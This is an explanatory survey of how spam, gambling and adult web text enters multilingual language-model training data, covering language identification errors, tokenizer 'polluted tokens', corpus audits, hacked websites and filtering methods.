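# Spam, gambling and adult web text in multilingual training data: effects on language models' output and safety

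## How web pages in many languages become training data

Large language models learn most of the world's languages from web pages, and outside English developers often filter those pages poorly. Gambling advertisements, adult listings, machine-translated filler and text in the wrong language then end up in the training data. Researchers call such unwanted text contamination. (Elsewhere in the field the word can also mean leaked test questions; here it never does.)

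Pieces of spam and gambling text from the web sometimes seem to resurface in a model's output. On 20 February 2026 Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, wrote a test plan in Japanese for a programmer, then produced an Armenian word and the Chinese phrase 天天中彩票, "win the lottery every day", in the middle of a request to run a command that would only have printed the date. The programmer posted the log on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread by Ryan_Rosztoczy1, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was two weeks old, according to the date on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Other users in the thread wondered whether the cause was polluted training data or a security incident. Judging between those explanations requires some knowledge of how web pages become training data.

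### From crawl to clean text

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes a new archive about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists Common Crawl as a source alongside the company's own crawler, GPTBot, and gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (the word-like units that a model reads). The summary mentions filters for quality and safety but does not give their results for any language.

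*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in turning 96 Common Crawl archives into a public dataset covering more than a thousand languages. The team first dropped every page whose address was on a blocklist of adult sites. Because such a list checks only addresses, it misses anything pasted into a page on a respectable site. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Chinese news page like this in mC4, an older multilingual dataset. Most of the page was ordinary news, but its beginning and end were spam, and one gambling phrase occurred 67 times.

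Next, language identification software labels each page with the language it appears to be in. The usual tools compare short runs of letters with those typical of each language, and they can assign only the labels they have. Common Crawl uses a detector that covers 160 languages. A widely used alternative, trained on Wikipedia, covers 176, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Penedo and colleagues chose one with 1,880 labels, because a page in a language without a label is either lost or grouped with another language. The software also makes mistakes on web text that it would not make on clean prose. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) shows an English footnote about Nigerian states labeled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a Chinese reference labeled as Hebrew.

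Such errors affect small languages most because they have so few pages. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and ten thousand pages in a small language. If the software mislabels one English page in ten thousand as the small language, it adds 100,000 wrong pages, and the text labeled as that language is about 91% English. Penedo and colleagues report false positives at that level in some languages that have a large close relative.

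A "small" language can be a low-resource language, which has little usable digital text however many people speak it, or a minority language, which is spoken by a minority of people in its country. Tibetan and Uyghur in China are both, and *MC²* (2023) contains only 2.2 gigabytes of Tibetan and 736 megabytes of Uyghur after cleaning. Swahili is low-resource, but it is a national language of Tanzania. Catalan is a minority language in Spain, but *Are Multilingual Models the Best Choice for Moderately Under-resourced Languages?* (2021) classes it as only moderately under-resourced. Most of the evidence about gambling text comes from Chinese, which is neither a low-resource nor a minority language.

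Once the pages have labels, filters remove those that look like poor text. The rules check how often words repeat, how long words are on average, how many lines end in punctuation, and whether the language's most common words appear. Sensible limits differ between languages (Chinese words are short, German words long), so Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting them in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Every other language gets its limits by formula. The lists of common words also needed correcting, because some small Wikipedias contain so much English that English words ranked highest. These rules probably catch a page of bare keywords more easily than a grammatical casino advertisement, which uses words in normal proportions.

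The removal of duplicates sounds like the natural remedy for spam, which is repetitive by design. It depends on what counts as a duplicate. Penedo and colleagues use MinHash, which compares whole documents. The method cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and reduces them to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. It then treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that two documents have in common, the chance of a match is

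1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The method has about a 77% chance of matching two pages that share three quarters of their runs, and about a one in 28,000 chance if they share a fifth. So it finds copies of a spam page quite well, but has almost no chance of detecting the same lottery banner on two different news articles.

Removing repeated passages works better against banners and can also improve language identification. *CCNet* (2019) removes duplicates before labelling languages, because English boilerplate such as cookie warnings makes pages in other languages look English. This order gave many more documents in low-resource languages a correct label. Penedo and colleagues use the opposite order.

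The last step is to repeat some of the remaining text, which is called up-sampling. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists it among the five standard parts of data preparation, and in *FineWeb2* a document can appear up to ten times. Any spam that passed the filters is repeated too if it is in a group of documents chosen for up-sampling.

### How a slogan becomes a token

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a longer phrase. The model's input and output consist only of these tokens. Nearly all current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted from a 1994 data-compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, then repeats.

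Here is an invented sample of seven words, as a tokenizer might meet it on a spam page:

bingo sing bingo lingo bingo in bingo

At the start every letter is its own token. Four rounds go as follows.

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 7 | n + g (6) | in |
| 2 | in + g | 6 | g + o (5) | ing |
| 3 | ing + o | 5 | b + ing (4) | ingo |
| 4 | b + ingo | 4 | l + ingo (1) | bingo |

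After four rounds, "bingo" is one token, while "sing" still takes two (s + ing), and the text has shrunk from 31 tokens to 9. The procedure gives a string its own token because the string is frequent, regardless of its meaning. It also keeps the useless fragment "ingo" in the vocabulary. Real tokenizers are built the same way from far more text, usually starting from bytes instead of letters and stopping when the vocabulary reaches a set size. OpenAI's recent one has about 200,000 tokens.

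Before building its vocabulary, a tokenizer splits the text into words, typically at the spaces, and no token can cross a split. An English slogan such as "Win the lottery every day" cannot become one token, but a Chinese slogan can, because Chinese has no spaces between words. *SuperBPE* (2025) notes that single tokens in Chinese and Japanese can cover several words or even a sentence. Zhang and colleagues list 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") among the tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They call such entries polluted tokens, meaning tokens whose text comes from spam, gambling or adult pages. The same amount of spam would therefore leave a less obvious mark in Vietnamese or Swahili, which use spaces, and a vocabulary without foreign-language slogans is weak evidence of clean data.

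The counts also include every occurrence, no matter how few pages they come from, so a page that repeats a phrase 67 times adds 67 to the phrase's count. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) could trace this effect in StarCoder2, a code model, because its tokenizer data is public. They found that one document containing run-on filler Latin had produced several long tokens by itself.

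### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a smaller sample of text, and then train the model on a much larger collection. The two may contain different amounts of spam. If a developer builds the tokenizer from a raw crawl and cleans the data afterwards, a spam slogan can stay in the vocabulary although it rarely appears in the training data. If only the sample is clean, the model trains on plenty of spam even though its vocabulary contains no spam tokens.

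Land and Bartolo call tokens "under-trained" if they appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. A comparison of two mostly English models of about the same size suggests how much a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's data matters. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B use nearly the same tokenizer, which was built on a collection called the Pile. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, and when Land and Bartolo tested the 993 tokens that looked most under-trained, it failed to reproduce 14 of them. OLMo was trained on different data and failed on 178, many of them strings of punctuation.

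A vocabulary reflects the sample used to train the tokenizer in some detail, because its merges are listed in order of frequency. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, so that pair must have been the most common one left after 51 merges. This suggests that the sample contained a lot of program code. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned thousands of such facts into a system of inequalities and solved it for the mix of languages. They estimated that GPT-4o's sample was 39% non-English, compared with about 1% for GPT-2.

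Developers also reuse vocabularies in later models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a tokenizer that extends the one from GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues found the same polluted tokens in GPT-5. The lottery phrase was thus in OpenAI's vocabulary by May 2024, when GPT-4o was released, and its presence there does not prove that a model released in 2026 was trained on gambling pages. The phrase's appearance in the Codex log is somewhat better evidence of such training because, as Land and Bartolo explain, training lowers the probability of any token that is never the correct next token.

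### Pretraining and safety training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability *p* to the actual next token, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A lottery banner counts as much as a news report of the same length. On a page that repeats one phrase dozens of times, the model can lower the penalty most easily by learning that the phrase follows itself.

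A pretrained model will continue a dangerous request about as readily as it will continue a recipe. Later safety training teaches it to refuse such requests. According to OpenAI's model card for the gpt-oss models, this training also makes them more robust to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Researchers measure the remaining weakness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a given test that a model answers harmfully.

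Developers do most of this work in a few major languages. Writing an example of a good refusal takes either a person who knows both the policy and the language or a model that writes and grades well in that language. Both are much easier to find for English than for Yoruba. Translating everything into hundreds of languages would multiply the cost. Developers can also use synthetic examples. OpenAI says it generates some for safety and some for languages with little training data, but doesn't say how much the two overlap.

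For the remaining languages, developers rely on training in English to carry over. A model pretrained on many languages seems to handle the same question similarly in each of them, so what it learns in English should also apply in the others. There is some evidence of this for knowledge. On a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. Guessing would score about 25%, so a good deal of knowledge carries over, though a good deal is also lost. These scores don't show whether refusals weaken at the same rate as knowledge. If refusals weaken faster, the model may still understand a harmful request in Yoruba but no longer decline it.

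### Accident, attack and the links to be tested

Foul play, which the forum users suspected, is different from accidental contamination. One user, writing from China, pointed out that online lotteries are illegal on the mainland and that their operators scatter advertisements across the web to find customers. The operators place that text deliberately, but not to influence language models, so its arrival in a training set is accidental contamination. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. The title of another thread, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, suggests a break-in, which would need no training data. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone which of these happened. The distinction matters for reading experiments because a poisoner, unlike a lottery operator, picks the words that do the most damage.

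Showing that contaminated web pages make a model less safe requires separate evidence for three claims. The first is that the training data for the language in question is contaminated. The second is that the contamination changes what the model writes, for instance by causing degenerate output (repeated fragments, sudden changes of language or advertising phrases unrelated to the task). The third is that it weakens the model's refusals. This last effect will be the hardest to attribute to contamination, because the languages with the worst-filtered pages are probably also the ones with the least safety training. A high attack success rate in Swahili, for example, would be consistent with either cause.

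## Audits of the web and of multilingual corpora

Hackers working for online casinos plant advertisements on the websites of universities, hospitals and ministries, and crawlers that visit those sites save the advertisements along with the sites' own text.

### Advertisements on hacked websites

The hackers want a higher place in search results. Search engines rank a page partly by the reputation of its site, so an advertisement on a ministry's website can appear above the same advertisement on a new domain. Spammers break into established sites to exploit this "domain authority", according to *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion. It mentions illicit online pharmacies that drew visitors from hacked .edu sites. Experts told Thai PBS World in February 2023 that Google keeps gambling sites out of its results, and that gangs use government addresses to get around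 the block.

Spammers can put advertisements on some websites without hacking them. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) examines websites that display part of a link's address on the page. A university's search page, for example, may print "No results for" followed by whatever words the link contained. If a spammer publishes a link containing an advertisement, the university's server produces a page showing the advertisement, and search engines index that page.

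Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025), in *Just Dork and Crawl*, measured gambling text on Indonesian websites between 27 May and 25 June 2025. A monitoring tool searched Google for nine gambling words on addresses ending in .id, and a crawler then visited each result and counted the words. The searches returned 453 pages, and 346 of them, on 147 websites, had been hacked. Most false alarms came from the search term "bet", which also matches "between" and "beta". Academic institutions ran 65 of the 147 sites and government bodies ran 39. Because the tool looked only for pages containing its keywords, these figures do not give the share of Indonesian pages that carry gambling text.

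Much of the text was invisible to visitors. On 51.7% of the pages, the attackers used a styling instruction that tells the browser not to display a passage, and on 22.8% they placed the text far outside the visible area. A crawler still receives the hidden words because it reads the page's code. One page contained "slot" 715 times. Whether the hidden words enter a training set depends on the program that extracts text from the code, and a program that ignores styling will keep them.

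Site owners made a first repair after a median of 33 hours, but the gambling text later came back on 150 of the pages. Quick repairs also help training data less than they help visitors, because a crawl copies whatever is on the page that day and an archive can keep that copy for years.

Official figures from Thailand are far larger. Thai PBS World reported in the same article that the country's cybersecurity agency had counted 26 million compromised pages on state websites in December 2022, about 8 million of them under the Ministry of Public Health. Two months later a minister put the total at more than 30 million web addresses across all 20 ministries. These totals probably exaggerate the number of break-ins, because a script on one hacked server can generate any number of pages. Police linked one group of 15 people to more than 115 state websites. The hacking continued after the crackdown.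 From August 2025 to early 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos tracked malware that promotes gambling sites through hacked web servers, and found it concentrated in Thailand and Vietnam.

The advertisements also appear on websites in other countries. Techpoint Africa, a Nigerian news site, describes Indonesian slot-machine pages on the website of Nigeria's financial crimes agency. A Nigerian government web address therefore does not guarantee that the text is in a Nigerian language.

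Indonesian also dominates in another kind of hijacking. When an organisation gives up a rented cloud server but leaves its web address pointing there, a stranger can claim the server and take over the address. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) reports search spam in 75% of the pages collected from such addresses. The most frequent word was "slot", with 144,108 occurrences, and *judi* (gambling) and *situs* (website) were third and fourth. Most of the doorway pages, which exist only to send visitors elsewhere, were about gambling and included material on the subject from Wikipedia. Filters for clumsy writing would probably accept this material.

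Comparable measurements for Chinese are harder to find. Zagi and colleagues cite a study of illegal gambling in China that found thousands of apps and domains and more than 140,000 suspicious servers, but these are the operators' own infrastructure and are little evidence of gambling text on other people's pages. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article on spam that "drowns out real conversations" on the Chinese web, but the article's evidence came from the longest entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary. The best direct evidence of gambling text on hacked sites therefore concerns Indonesian and Thai, both national languages with tens of millions of speakers.

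### What the corpus audits counted

Hacked pages can affect language models only if their text passes the filters. To check whether it does, researchers read random samples from finished datasets, or corpora.

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 corpora, each of them one language's part of one of five public datasets. Two of the datasets, mC4 and OSCAR, consist of ordinary web text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, pair sentences with their supposed translations. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) examined a crawl they had made at Google. HPLT, a European project that publishes web text in almost 200 languages, has audited two of its own releases. Burchell and colleagues (2025) describe version 2 in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, and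 Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe version 3 in *HPLT 3.0*. The *MC²* team checked existing Uyghur and Tibetan data before collecting its own.

| Audit | Sample | Readers | Adult text | Gambling and other spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caswell and colleagues | 17 languages, 100 to 1,000 sentences each | Speakers of the language or a close relative | Not counted | Not counted |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | 205 corpora, up to about 100 lines each | 51 volunteers, some without the language | Counted | Not counted |
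| *MC²* | 654 Uyghur websites, 100 Tibetan pages | The research team | Not counted | Not counted |
| Burchell and colleagues | 22 languages, 200 documents each (600 for Russian) | Native or fluent speakers | Counted | Part of "unnatural" text |
| Oepen and colleagues | 23 languages, 50 to 1,000 documents each | Native or fluent speakers | Counted | Part of "unnatural" text |

None of the five audits has a category for gambling. The HPLT readers marked a document as unnatural if it was, for example, a list of search keywords or mostly menus and standard phrases, so a well-written casino review could pass as natural. Kreutzer and colleagues asked their volunteers whether a line was in the right language and, for paired sentences, whether the translation was right, so a casino advertisement in good Swahili counts as correct. They also told the volunteers to be lenient, because they wanted an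 upper limit on quality.

Even so, 15 of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 had fewer than half their sampled lines correct. The table gives averages that weight every language equally. The volunteers gave each line one of the other labels and also flagged adult text.

| Dataset | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
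| CCAligned | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 5.3% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 0.0% |
| OSCAR | 87% | – | 6% | 7% | 0.5% |
| mC4 | 72% | – | 16% | 11% | 0.4% |

Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches to judge its lines. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their judgments with those of proficient speakers where they could. For CCAligned, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time, so its figures for individual languages are rough. Agreement for OSCAR was 98%, even with all the finer labels.

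### Why rare languages fill up with other languages

Even accurate language identification software can swamp a rare language with mislabelled pages, and Caswell and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let *x* be the share of the web that is in the language, *r* the share of those pages that the software recognises, and *f* the share of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. Then the share of the resulting corpus that is really in the language is

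*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Suppose 1,000 of a billion pages are in the language, and the software finds all of them (*r* = 1) but mislabels 0.01% of the rest as that language. The resulting corpus has about 100,000 wrong pages and 1,000 right ones, so 99% of it is in other languages. The same software does well when the language is common enough.

| Pages in the language, per billion | Wrong pages added | Share of the corpus in the right language |
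|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99,900 | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 99,000 | 99% |

A corpus for a language with 1,000 pages would be 90% correct only if the language-identification software mislabeled no more than about one page in nine million. Ordinary tests of this software do not reveal the problem because they contain similar amounts of text in every language.

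Caswell and colleagues trained a model to identify 224 languages and used it on about 100 billion web documents. Its median score on clean test text was nearly 97%. They discarded every sentence whose label differed from that of its document. When people read samples of what remained, they found that only about 5% of the sentences for the median language were in the right language. The figure was 1% for Zhuang, a minority language of China, 2% for Swiss German and 5% for Oromo, which is spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Divehi, the national language of the Maldives, reached 99%, partly because no other language uses its script.

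The errors were also systematic. Half of the "Oromo" text consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. The example in the paper is a meaningless string of essay topics and looks like an advertisement for an essay-writing service. Most of the "Chechen" text was Russian with a space between every two letters. Text with odd or repetitive spelling seems especially likely to be mislabeled, and keyword spam is both odd and repetitive. Spam in a large language may therefore end up in the corpora of small languages more often than ordinary prose does.

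Text can also be mislabeled when the software has no label for its language. HPLT 3.0 had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so most of that text went into the Bosnian corpus. Native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the Bosnian documents, and their judgments put the share in the wrong language at 66% to 75% (95% confidence interval). In mC4, Kreutzer and colleagues found that 58% of the Shona lines were in another language, often Kinyarwanda. Shona is a major language of Zimbabwe, and Kinyarwanda is spoken mostly in Rwanda.

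Two teams found text in other languages labelled as Uyghur. In Caswell and colleagues' crawl, most of the text labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their software could recognise those languages only in Cyrillic. The *MC²* team later checked all 654 websites behind the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a dataset that combines mC4 and OSCAR, and found that 16% of the text was Kazakh or Arabic. The share was 33% in the Uyghur part of OSCAR. The team knew of no open corpus of Kazakh in Arabic script, but it recovered 65 megabytes of such text from the Uyghur part of CulturaX. Labelling whole websites is quick and makes mix-ups between languages easy to find, but it would miss a gambling banner on a genuine Uyghur news site.

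The same team read 100 Tibetan pages from CulturaX and found leftover headers or footers on 42% of them. It did not count spam in either language.

Corpora for languages closely related to a larger language contain the most text in the wrong language. In HPLT 3.0, between 19% and 31% of the documents labelled as Asturian, a minority language in Spain, were in another language, mostly Spanish. Oepen and colleagues also ran language identification software on individual segments of text. It labelled only 2% of the Sicilian corpus as Sicilian and 76% as Italian, and only 2% of the Cantonese corpus as Cantonese and 76% as Chinese. These results may overstate the problem, because software that confuses two languages in whole documents will probably confuse them in short passages too.

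### Adult and gambling text

Most samples contained little pornography. Burchell and colleagues found 2% or less in 21 of their 22 languages, and 6% in Turkish. These figures include only what the HPLT version 2 pipeline's filter for pornographic sites missed. In HPLT 3.0, Finnish stood out at 2% to 4% and Norwegian Bokmål at 2% to 7%.

CCAligned was much worse. Adult material made up 5.3% of its text on average and more than 10% in at least nine languages, including Oromo (24%), Wolof (18%), Nepali (14%) and Latvian (14%). In the sample for Wolof, a language of Senegal, none of the sentence pairs was correct, and volunteers marked 98% of them as being in the wrong language or not language at all. Nearly all of the adult material must have been in those pairs, so a model trained on the Wolof data would have seen junk labelled as Wolof and hardly any pornography actually written in it.

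In OSCAR, by contrast, adult text appeared mainly in languages with large corpora. The volunteers flagged 5% of the French lines, 4% of the Dutch and 3% of the Spanish, but none in almost all of the small corpora. Weighting languages by corpus size raises OSCAR's average from 0.5% to 1.6% and lowers CCAligned's from 5.3% to 2.9%. mC4 had little adult text in any language, probably because its makers had dropped pages containing words from a list of obscenities.

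Small samples make all of these figures imprecise. If a reader finds no adult lines among 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or three million lines in a corpus of a hundred million.

Counts of frequent phrases cover the whole dataset, and they make the problem look larger. Oepen and colleagues listed the most common phrases in each language of HPLT 3.0 and found these among them:

| Language | Phrase | Occurrences |
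|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *prostitutas* (prostitutes) | 549 million |
| French | *site de rencontre* (dating site) | 100 million |
| Finnish | *porno* | 55 million |
| Indonesian | *slot online* | 33 million |
| Indonesian | *judi online* (online gambling) | 24 million |
| Azerbaijani | *mostbet* (a betting brand) | 20 million |
| Dutch | *online casino* | 13 million |
| Khmer | *jackpot party slots* | 435,000 |
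| Javanese | *tohan maén bal* (football betting) | 35,000 |

The Spanish corpus has 725 million documents, and *prostitutas* occurs about three times for every four of them, but readers judged at most about 1% of Spanish documents to be pornographic. Both figures can be right if the word is concentrated in a few documents. If all of its occurrences were in that 1%, each of those documents would contain the word about 76 times on average, which is believable for a page of listings that repeats a phrase for every town. The share of bad documents is therefore a poor guide to how often a spam phrase appears in the training data.

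The phrase counts are almost the only evidence of gambling text in the corpora. None of the seven languages with listed betting phrases was among the 23 in which people read documents for HPLT 3.0. Kreutzer and colleagues did not sample Indonesian or Thai in either mC4 or OSCAR. The audits that could show how much gambling text ends up in the corpora therefore largely omit the languages with the best evidence of it on hacked websites. A count of 33 million also does not distinguish advertisements from news reports about online gambling, although ordinary reporting would be unlikely to make *mostbet* one of the most frequent words in Azerbaijani.

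Betting and adult phrases were more prominent in the new release than in version 2, even though the team had removed near-identical documents. It did this across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, where it did so within each crawl. The removal of duplicates may have had no part in the increase, because the new release also draws on far more Common Crawl data and contains fewer repeated Wikipedia pages. Still, the result is consistent with the fact that comparing whole documents is a poor way to catch repeated banners.

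The evidence on Chinese depends on the method. A volunteer accepted 92 of 100 lines from the Chinese part of mC4 and flagged none as adult. But the news page on which Zhang and colleagues found a gambling phrase repeated 67 times also came from mC4. A Chinese lottery slogan is correct Chinese, so a sample could contain several and still be rated highly.

### Machine translation and small Wikipedias

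Machine-translated text is even harder to count than gambling text. Kreutzer and colleagues call it an important gap in their audit, along with text from bots and templates. Oepen and colleagues included "very obvious machine translation" in their unnatural category, but gave no separate figure for it. Fluent readers will probably miss good machine translations, so audits may detect less of this text as translation software improves, even if the true amount rises.

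The Javanese corpus contains *totoan piala donya* ("World Cup betting") 17,000 times, as well as the phrase for football betting. Indonesian gambling sites have little need to write in Javanese, since most of their customers read Indonesian. Someone may have run the pages through translation software to attract more searches, although the audit offers no direct evidence of that.

Wikipedia matters more for small languages than for large ones. It supplied 85% of HPLT 3.0's documents in Santali, which is spoken in eastern India, and 76% of those in Ligurian, a minority language in Italy. If contributors to such a Wikipedia produce many articles with templates or translation software, those articles can make up most of the corpus. Caswell and colleagues found a similar problem in the training data for their language identification software. The text for some languages, especially text from Wikipedia,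 was full of special characters and templated passages, often based on censuses. Software trained on such text to identify a language will then select similar text from the web.

Some of the machine translation in training data is deliberate. The HPLT project translates high-quality English documents to produce training text for languages that have little. A model trained on these translations may learn a somewhat English-like version of the language, but their content is better than that of spam pages.

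### Are smaller languages worse off?

Text in the wrong language is a bigger problem for smaller languages. In mC4, the rank correlation between the size of a corpus and its share of correct lines was 0.66, where 1 would mean that a larger corpus always had a higher share. The correlation was weaker but still positive in the other four datasets, including OSCAR, at 0.37. On average, 72% of mC4's lines were correct when every language counted equally, compared with 93% when languages were weighted by size. A developer who checks random lines from mC4 will see text from one of its eight largest languages more than 63% of the time, and could easily conclude that the data is fine.

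A small corpus can still be good, and quality depends on the method of collection as well as the size of the language. OSCAR's samples were 98% correct for Swahili and 100% for Basque, a minority language in Spain and France. OSCAR labels each line separately, which Kreutzer and colleagues think may explain its low share of text in the wrong language. In mC4, only 40% of lines were correct for Marathi, which has more than 80 million speakers in India.

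By contrast, neither audit gives any sign that spam increases as languages get smaller. In HPLT version 2, readers judged 25% of the Chinese documents, 18% of the Russian and 13% of the English to be unnatural. The figure was 3% for Scottish Gaelic and for Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's written standards, and zero for Bengali. These comparisons are shaky because readers disagree about what is unnatural. One Czech reader judged 34% of documents unnatural and another 1%. The Chinese figure also fell to between 2% and 8% in version 3, after the team introduced a separate category for menu fragments and similar leftover page text.

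A commercial explanation seems likely, because advertisers write for people who can pay, and a language with few readers online offers few customers. The smallest corpora often have a different source. Religious websites supplied nearly all of HPLT 3.0's documents in Bemba, a language of Zambia, and 98% of those in Chokwe, which is spoken in Angola and neighbouring countries. Gambling text seems to be most common in languages with mid-sized corpora, such as Indonesian, Thai and Azerbaijani, where advertisers can make money and developers probably test their filters less than they do for English. The evidence for this is thin because nobody has read comparable samples from all of these languages.

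Kreutzer and colleagues also compared their audit results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data, to see whether bad data was linked to worse translation. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text and 0.66 with the amount of text. Its correlation with the product of the two, which is roughly the amount of correct text, was 0.73. The model's problem in small languages may therefore have been less the presence of bad text than a shortage of good text.

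Pretraining usually uses only the text of a corpus, not its language label, so an English casino page in the Wolof corpus adds little to the many English casino pages already in the training data. The wrong label matters more when developers up-sample small languages to make up for their size, because repeating the Wolof corpus ten times adds far less Wolof than they expect.

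## Tests of methods for detecting and filtering contaminated text

Recall is the share of bad pages that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the pages it catches that are bad. Developers seldom publish either figure for gambling or adult text in languages other than English. They more often report how well a model does on benchmarks after training on the filtered text, which tests the whole cleaning process at once.

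### Blocked addresses and word lists

In *GlotCC*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) compared the web addresses in a dataset covering more than a thousand languages with a public blocklist of 3.5 million adult domains. They labelled the matching pages but did not remove them, mainly because such a list can also include harmless sites.

A word list filters pages by their text. Kargaran and colleagues started with an existing list of pornographic keywords, mostly Chinese, and added the adult and gambling terms they found among Chinese entries longer than three characters in the vocabulary of GPT-4o's tokenizer. Collecting terms this way would work less well for languages written with spaces, such as Indonesian or Vietnamese. The team later checked pages in 653 languages by hand, but only for whether they were in the right language (on average 93% were), so it is unclear how much adult text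 the list catches.

*WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful way to choose the words, used for Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Yu and colleagues calculated how many documents contain each suspicious word and how densely it occurs in them, and language experts then examined the most important cases in context. Measuring density makes sense because a news report may use "casino" three times while a spam page uses it hundreds of times. Yu and colleagues report that the procedure reduced false alarms, but they don't say by how much.

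### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on a list. Many recent classifiers first use a language model to turn the text into a series of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A smaller program then learns which embeddings belong to bad pages. If the embedding model covers many languages, labelled examples in one language can also help the classifier detect bad pages in others.

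Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pornography, gambling, drugs and violence, translating some examples to make up for shortages. In a test that pooled their five languages, the classifier's recall for harmful text was 72% and its precision was 59%. It wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless documents.

The classifier's precision would be lower in the corpus itself, where only about 4.5% of sampled documents had safety problems. Out of 100,000 documents, 4,500 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 3,240 of them but also flag about 5,800 of the 95,500 harmless ones. Removing all the flagged documents would reduce the harmful share from 4.5% to 1.4%, but nearly two thirds of the removed documents would be harmless. The pooled figures also don't show whether performance differs between languages such as Thai and Russian.

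Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) report in *Mangosteen* that the Thai part of FineWeb2 contains pages from gambling websites, even though it had already been filtered with a blocklist of web addresses and rules adjusted for Thai. They trained one filter for obscene text and another for gambling, both on Thai examples.

Other classifiers detect different kinds of harm. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model, describes separate classifiers for Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Their main training labels cover violence, abuse and several kinds of bias. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, but a lottery advertisement would probably score low.

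A classifier can also do well in tests and then fail on web pages. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained several on tweets labelled for hate speech and bullying. The best scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Two of them flagged 79% and 75% of a gigabyte of English web text from OSCAR as harmful, though OSCAR's own labels marked only 23 documents in it as adult. A classifier trained on adult web pages and clean text still flagged 65%. All its clean text came from curated collections such as Wikipedia and company emails, so it may have learned to tell web pages from curated text.

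### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had given each word a probability of 1/4, as in a choice among four equally likely words. Filters use very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, because these can process a large crawl without expensive hardware.

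The usual method, which CCNet introduced, is to train a language model on Wikipedia and discard pages with high perplexity. Yu and colleagues used it to cut their Korean data by 37% and their data in other languages by 30% to 50%. The discarded pages will include gibberish and keyword lists, but probably also slang, dialect and poetry, because none of these resembles an encyclopedia. A fluent casino review can easily pass the filter.

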